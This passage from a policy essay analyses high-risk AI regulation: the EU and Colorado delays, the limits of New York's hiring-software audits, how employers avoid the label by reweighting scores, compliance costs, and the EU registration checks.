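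Both retreats show how strongly cost and competition influence these laws. The EU regulation says that missing standards and delays with national authorities would have raised companies' costs too much to justify keeping the original date. In Colorado, the change followed growing concern about overregulation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the EU's delay and the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws to the same concern. The Colorado law's sponsor told CBS News that the original had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

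Another reason, besides cost, was that companies would have struggled to follow technical standards that didn't exist, which was partly the fault of the EU's own institutions. But neither place had tried the high-risk duties, so lawmakers were responding to expected costs and had no record of what the duties would have prevented. Companies can estimate the cost of an assessment fairly easily, but people don't yet know whether it would protect them.

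The EU's delay also gives vendors an incentive to be less cautious. If a vendor lawfully sells even one copy of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A vendor could therefore save money by launching early and putting off improvements. Under the original Act, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

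### More testing or more paperwork?

New York's 116 audits are the best evidence that a high-risk label can lead to testing. Before the law, applicants could see almost no figures on how hiring software treated different groups. Some employers may already have tested in private, so the number of tests the law added is unknown. In California, the cannabis regulator assessed the risks of its packaging checker, and the technology department reviewed it under state policy before public launch. That is how such rules should work, although an error by the checker would do relatively little harm.

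But an audit can meet the law's requirements and reveal very little. For tools that score candidates, New York's law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, though the employer may use a different cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit will show no difference between the two groups. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, women are a ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

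Gerchick and colleagues also found that some audits used "test data" instead of the employer's own records, and that many lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Most audits reported results that met the four-fifths rule, but the tools could often have broken it, depending on the sex or race of the applicants whose data was missing. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require evidence that the tool picks good candidates.

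Paperwork can still help if somebody uses it. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published audit as a starting point, and California's first inventory drew attention because it was so implausible. But New York's regulator often didn't know which employers to question, whereas bank supervisors can question a lender about its model tests and the FDA can keep a device off the market.

### Avoiding the label

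An organisation can also change its system, or its description of the system, so that the duties no longer apply. New York's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit. It could avoid the audit by cutting the score's weight to 33% and raising the others to 33.5% each, though the software would still have almost as much influence.

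Nobody outside these companies knows how many have made such a change. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research which found that industry lobbying influenced the law's definition of a covered tool, so at least some companies cared which tools the law covered. In the EU, the 2026 amendment gives more weight to a vendor's stated purpose in deciding whether AI is a safety component of a product. But a system still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever purpose the vendor states.

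Redesigning a system to avoid a label may be an improvement. If an employer stops rejecting people automatically and has recruiters read their applications, the software has less autonomy, which is what the law's supporters wanted. But recruiters tend to follow the software's recommendations, as the University of Washington experiment found. If they approve nearly every ranking, the employer has avoided the audit without reducing the harm.

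The evidence that labels make organisations abandon useful tools is even weaker. California State University ended a trial of a chatbot for screening job applications in October 2025, but the inventory doesn't give a reason. The California Science Center told the technology department that it had switched off the AI features of its camera system and had no plans to use them. Caution, cost or poor performance could explain either decision, and an organisation is right to drop a tool that performs badly in a test.

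Fixed costs are a more plausible reason for employers to drop useful tools. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the software saves $10 per applicant. An employer with 500 applicants a year saves $5,000 and will drop the software, while one with 100,000 applicants saves $1 million and will pay for the audit. Each applicant faces the same possible harm, so the law deters small employers for reasons unrelated to how severe that harm is. Vendors can reduce this effect by sharing one audit among many customers, but the results may then be a poor guide to how the software treats any one employer's applicants.

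Governments worry about such costs for themselves too. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislative staff in California estimated that assessing the state's own high-risk algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an inventory that listed no such algorithms. In 2026, lawmakers dropped a bill that would have stopped state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems.

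Ozer and Hirsch worry that states abandon too few AI tools. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), they argue that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to planning how to use it without first deciding whether they should. Most laws that label AI high-risk do little to change this, because the duties they impose begin only once an organisation has chosen to use AI.

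### One label for different tasks

Critics object that broad labels ignore differences between tasks. The EU's list is more precise than a list of sectors, but it still treats some very different decisions alike. Credit scoring is high-risk whether the loan is for a house or a washing machine. The list covers AI that prices life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The credit category also leaves out software that detects financial fraud, although a false alarm could freeze an account someone needs to pay rent.

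Broad categories can also be hard to apply. In 2023, the German institute appliedAI sorted 106 business AI systems using drafts of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but couldn't place the other 40%. The final Act has clearer exceptions, so the uncertain share may now be smaller. But a vendor that can't tell whether its system is high-risk may pay for unnecessary checks or treat the system as low-risk to save money.

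Canada's questionnaire deals with this objection by grading each system, but it relies more on the judgement of the department that wants to use the system. A rule that covered all hiring software would burden some harmless tools, but employers would find it harder to avoid than New York's rule about relative weight. More precise rules depend more on how organisations classify their own systems, so they need more outside checks.

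The EU's registration rule could help authorities check whether vendors wrongly treat their systems as exempt. From December 2027, vendors must register systems that fall within Annex III's areas but that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, though the 2026 amendment reduced the information they have to provide. Authorities could then inspect a random sample of these systems. If 20 out of 100 were actually high-risk, authorities would know that misclassification was common, which they could not learn from a count of published audits like New York's. This check would still miss vendors that neither comply nor register, so authorities would also need to look at which systems deployers are using.
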